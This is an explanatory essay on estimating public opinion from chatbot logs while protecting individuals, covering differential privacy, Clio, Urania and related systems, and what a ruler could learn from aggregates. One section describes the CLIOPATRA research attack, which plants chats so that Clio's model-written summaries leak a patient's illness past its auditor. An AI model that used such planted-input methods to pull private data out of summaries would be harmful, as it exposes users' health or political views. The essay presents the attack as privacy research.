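A ministry can estimate how many people disapprove of the government without finding out who they are, even if it receives each person's answer separately. The statistician S. L. Warner proposed a way to do this in 1965, called randomised response. Chance makes some of the answers false, so nobody can tell whether a particular one is true. Researchers have used versions of this method to ask about drug use, tax evasion and illegal abortions.

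### Answers that are false on purpose

Suppose an app asks 10,000 users whether they disapprove of the government. With probability t it sends the provider the user's real answer, and otherwise it sends the opposite. If t is 0.73 and 30% of users disapprove, the provider receives a "yes" from 73% of the critics and 27% of everyone else, which is about 41% of all users:

0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 = 0.408

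The provider knows t, so it can work backwards:

**true share = (reported share − (1 − t)) / (2t − 1)**

Here the formula gives (0.408 − 0.27) / 0.46, or 0.30. It is the same formula that corrects for a classifier's mistakes, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to t, except that the app adds the errors deliberately. These errors widen the margin of error from just under one percentage point either way to about two, and the provider would need more than five times as many users to make up the difference.

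A single "yes" still reveals something. An official who knew the national figure would start by putting the chance that a user was a critic at 30%, and her "yes" would raise it to 54%. Differential privacy sets a limit on how much anyone can learn in this way. A method is differentially private if one person's data can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor:

**P(result given her data) ≤ e^ε × P(same result given different data)**

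Here e is about 2.72, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The app sends "yes" with probability 0.73 for a critic and 0.27 for anyone else, a ratio of about 2.7, or e, so ε is 1. When a system publishes only totals, the usual comparison is between the results with and without her data, and many systems add a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

| ε | Chance that the app tells the truth | Chance that a user who reported "yes" is a critic | Margin of error with 10,000 users |
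|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 32% | 20 points |
| 1 | 73% | 54% | 2 points |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 1 point |

The protection weakens if the app asks every month and makes a fresh random choice each time, because the values of ε add up. If nine of a user's twelve reports were "yes", the official could be more than 99% sure that she was a critic. The app could store its first report and repeat it, but the provider would then miss any changes in her opinion.

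Deniability also fails to protect users if the police don't care about making mistakes. Of the 4,080 users who reported "yes" in the example, 1,890 would not be critics. A careful prosecutor could not charge anyone on that evidence, but a police force that tolerates false alarms, as Jennifer Pan says Chinese officials do, could put all 4,080 on a watch list.

### Adding the noise later

Randomising answers on users' phones protects them from the provider. Alternatively, the provider can collect the true answers, count them and add random noise to the total. One person can change the count by only one, so a little noise is enough to hide any individual's answer. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, the noise would usually change the count by three people or fewer, or 0.03 percentage points in a sample of 10,000. This is far more precise than randomising each answer, but it protects users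 only from people who see the published figure. The provider still has everyone's true answer, and the police can demand it.

Adding random noise on a woman's phone to disguise her answer about the president is pointless if the chatbot provider also stores the chat in which she called him a thief.

Google has built a system that avoids both problems, which Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. Users' devices upload encrypted text, a language model sorts it into labels inside a trusted execution environment, and the system releases only totals with noise added. In an example from slides published by USENIX (2026), a transcript contains a phone number and a home address, but the analyst sees only how often common labels such as "business meeting" occur. The system withholds rare labels such as "alien encounter". According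 to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, outsiders can inspect what the server is allowed to compute. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes another design that adds cryptography so that users do not have to rely on the hardware alone.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Providers also want to find subjects nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic's system for this is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

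1. A language model reads each conversation and summarises, for example, what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. The software groups conversations that have similar summaries.
3. It drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
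5. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see only the descriptions and sizes of the groups that remain. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a ministry could process ten million for about $5,000.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data.

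The accuracy figure covers the subjects of conversations, not users' opinions, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using it to support judgements about users' emotions. A model required to assign an attitude to every conversation will do so even when the user expressed none. When classifying attitudes to exercise such as running, it might label someone who wants book recommendations as disliking running. A ministry studying opinions of the president would get similarly meaningless results unless the model had a "no opinion" option. Grouping the same chats twice also produces different groups, so Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

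In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside teams use it, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says badly worded questions were hard to catch because nobody could read the chats. The teams tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. For this reason, Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions. An analyst measuring opinion would have the same difficulty, because she could not label a sample of the chats by hand to correct for the classifier's mistakes.

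Anthropic can also switch off some of Clio's protections. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that Clio never analyses a specific individual, but this appears to cover only research on usage. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Before the 2024 American elections, it ran Clio on conversations about US politics and voting and removed some accounts, mostly for campaigning tasks that broke its published rules. A government that controlled a provider could use the same settings to look for critics.

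### An attack on Clio

Published summaries can expose individuals even when the provider keeps its privacy protections on. For *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz built their own copy of Clio and filled it with real public chats and some invented medical ones. Their attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and planted chats that were likely to be grouped with the patient's and to make the software reveal the illness.

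With the most vulnerable models, the attack produced an answer for 65% of the patients, and with Anthropic's own models for 17%, and those answers were almost always right. The attack was much less effective on larger collections. Among 100,000 chats, it recovered 2% of the illnesses from a copy running Anthropic's models, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. But in a test on smaller collections, Clio's auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries that gave away an illness. A political opinion could presumably leak in the same way.

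Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical because an outsider would not know the study's question or dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from an enormous volume of traffic. Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the 2026 results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the design of a study and plant chats. The specialists' test does not settle this, because they worked from finished results and had no chance to plant chats. A stranger would probably find the attack very hard, but a secret police force with a contact on the research team might not.

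### Guarantees and lost detail

Researchers at Google have built systems whose privacy protection does not depend on a model following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the first, *Urania*, which adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it counts them. Each conversation can contribute at most five keywords from a fixed list. The model that describes a group receives only the keywords that rank as most common after noise is added to their counts, so it cannot repeat a secret from someone's chat.

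Stronger privacy settings reduce detail. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that Urania captured, compared with a simplified version of Clio, fell from 72% to 8%. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5, which lets one conversation change the probability of a result by a factor of nearly 150. A formal guarantee provides little protection if ε is large enough. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε at 25, between 15% and 51% of their answers were right, depending on the models. With ε at 50, between 58% and 100% were right.

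*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which a model picks keywords from each conversation. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and discards rare keywords, and a model turns the rest into a list of topics. The software then sorts the conversations into these topics and repeats the process within each topic. Under strict privacy the topics become broader, whereas Urania's groups become partly random. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, and an analyst could mistake a plausible guess for a topic found in the conversations.

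A list of topics doesn't show which kinds of people hold which opinions, and an analyst needs to know that for weighting. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by producing a table of invented records with roughly the same patterns as the real ones. If older users complain more about pensions in the real logs, they should also do so in the table. On WildChat, these tables gave correct answers to factual questions 12.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier method did, but the analyst has to decide in advance what to ask.

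Strong privacy protection requires adding noise to the results, which matters less in very large samples. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applies Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images, and reports about 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04. If that entire privacy budget were used for one simple count, the noise would usually be under 75 conversations. That is negligible in a total of 2.1 million but would make the count for a group of 50 unreliable. The noise also prevented precise comparisons of the language people used for different purposes. A ruler using such a system would see mass discontent clearly but could not detect a group of ten plotters.

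The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so for someone with 100 conversations in the sample, ε could reach 4, which allows a factor of about 55. Google's system with sealed processors protects individuals better because it applies an ε of 1 to each user when it decides which labels to reveal. Urania, Calliope and SHIP also leave the provider with the original logs, so a warrant could still obtain someone's chats.

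### What a ruler could learn without names

All these methods protect individuals while revealing what the population believes. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's chats barely affect the published figure, but it does not limit how useful that figure is to their government. Anthropic takes a similar view in its list of harms that its data releases must avoid. It does not consider learning about large numbers of anonymous users a harm to their privacy, and gives the example of finding out that some Claude users are job hunting.

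That is reasonable for job hunting. A finding that 40% of a country's users wanted the president gone would also expose no individual, but it would give the president an estimate of opposition that he could not get from a frightened crowd. He could use it to decide whether to mobilise his police without knowing anyone's name.

Aggregate results can also hurt people whom nobody has identified. If 90% of users in a mining town criticise the government, the police may treat everyone there as an opponent, including people who have never used a chatbot. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk to groups. Anthropic's approach is to address it when designing and approving each study, which works only if the people who approve the study care what happens to the groups being studied.

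Better protection might improve the ruler's estimate, because people who felt safe would say more. A ruler who wanted honest answers would then have a reason to protect his critics. But they would have to believe that he was protecting them, and a promise of encryption had no detectable effect in Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan. Randomised response with a real coin has an advantage here, because a person can toss the coin herself but can't watch a server add noise.

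### Publishing the results to everyone

If the provider published every result, the ruler would learn nothing that his subjects did not. People who detested him and thought they were unusual would also find out how many others agreed with them.

In the model of the ruler's gamble, though, the ruler's average payoff is the same whether the figure is published or only he sees it. An unpopular ruler would mobilise his forces when it came out. Publication would hurt him only if it brought more people onto the streets than his police could handle, or made the police less willing to act. Autocrats who keep their opinion polls secret presumably fear something like this.

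A foreign company could publish figures for a country whose own companies would not dare to. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) shows that comparisons between countries are possible, although it studied how people used Microsoft's Copilot, not their opinions. It took at most 20 conversations from each user, which limits the influence of heavy users, and left out countries with fewer than 50 users. Selection bias would still be severe in countries where few people use the foreign service, and the ruler could also read the published figures.

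The case for publishing is stronger in democracies. Anthropic points out that a few companies hold the data on how people use AI, and argues that outsiders should be able to study it. Publishing counts of voters' worries would also remove the advantage one party could gain by buying them from a company. However, publication would give parties a reason to manipulate the figures, and a party could use automated accounts to fill the logs with complaints about its opponents. Anthropic has already used Clio to find networks of automated accounts producing spam.

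### Asking people instead

A provider could ask people openly for their opinions. In an AI-led interview, a chatbot asks a consenting participant a researcher's questions and follows up on the answers. Anthropic interviews Claude users this way. Its terms for sessions after 23 March 2026 allow it to share responses with outside researchers or journalists, subject to participants' choices during the session. It may also combine the responses with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude. Under the terms for sessions in December 2025, Anthropic removed user identifiers before its product and research teams reviewed responses, but its safety staff could review any that the company had flagged for breaking its rules.

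In an interview study, researchers can ask every participant about the government, whereas few chatbot users bring it up themselves. They can also invite a random sample of the population. Alternatively, people can share their existing chats with researchers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people chose to share for payment.

But asking for consent brings back the weaknesses of opinion polls. People who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse, and they know somebody will study what they say. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users may also lead them towards stronger opinions. In a police state, refusing an official interview could look disloyal, so consent would mean little. The interviewer could use randomised response for the question that is most dangerous to answer, which would partly protect people even if they doubted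 the interviewer's promises.

### Collecting nothing

The last option is to keep no chats and count no opinions. It is the only option that denies a ruler both the names of people who hold an opinion and an estimate of how many do. This is a strong argument for it in countries where the government jails its critics.

Without any analysis of private chats, a health ministry would lose an early warning that medicines were running out, and a provider would find it harder to detect networks of abusive accounts. Anthropic says that sharing no data "leaves the world navigating this technological change blind". A ruler without chat logs would also keep using informers, who report people by name.

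A compromise would be to let a sealed system count complaints about medicines, rents and pensions, but not opinions of the government. Officials could then fix practical problems without secretly polling people about the president. But a ministry that knew how many people in each town were waiting for unpaid pensions would still have a fair idea of where to expect protests.
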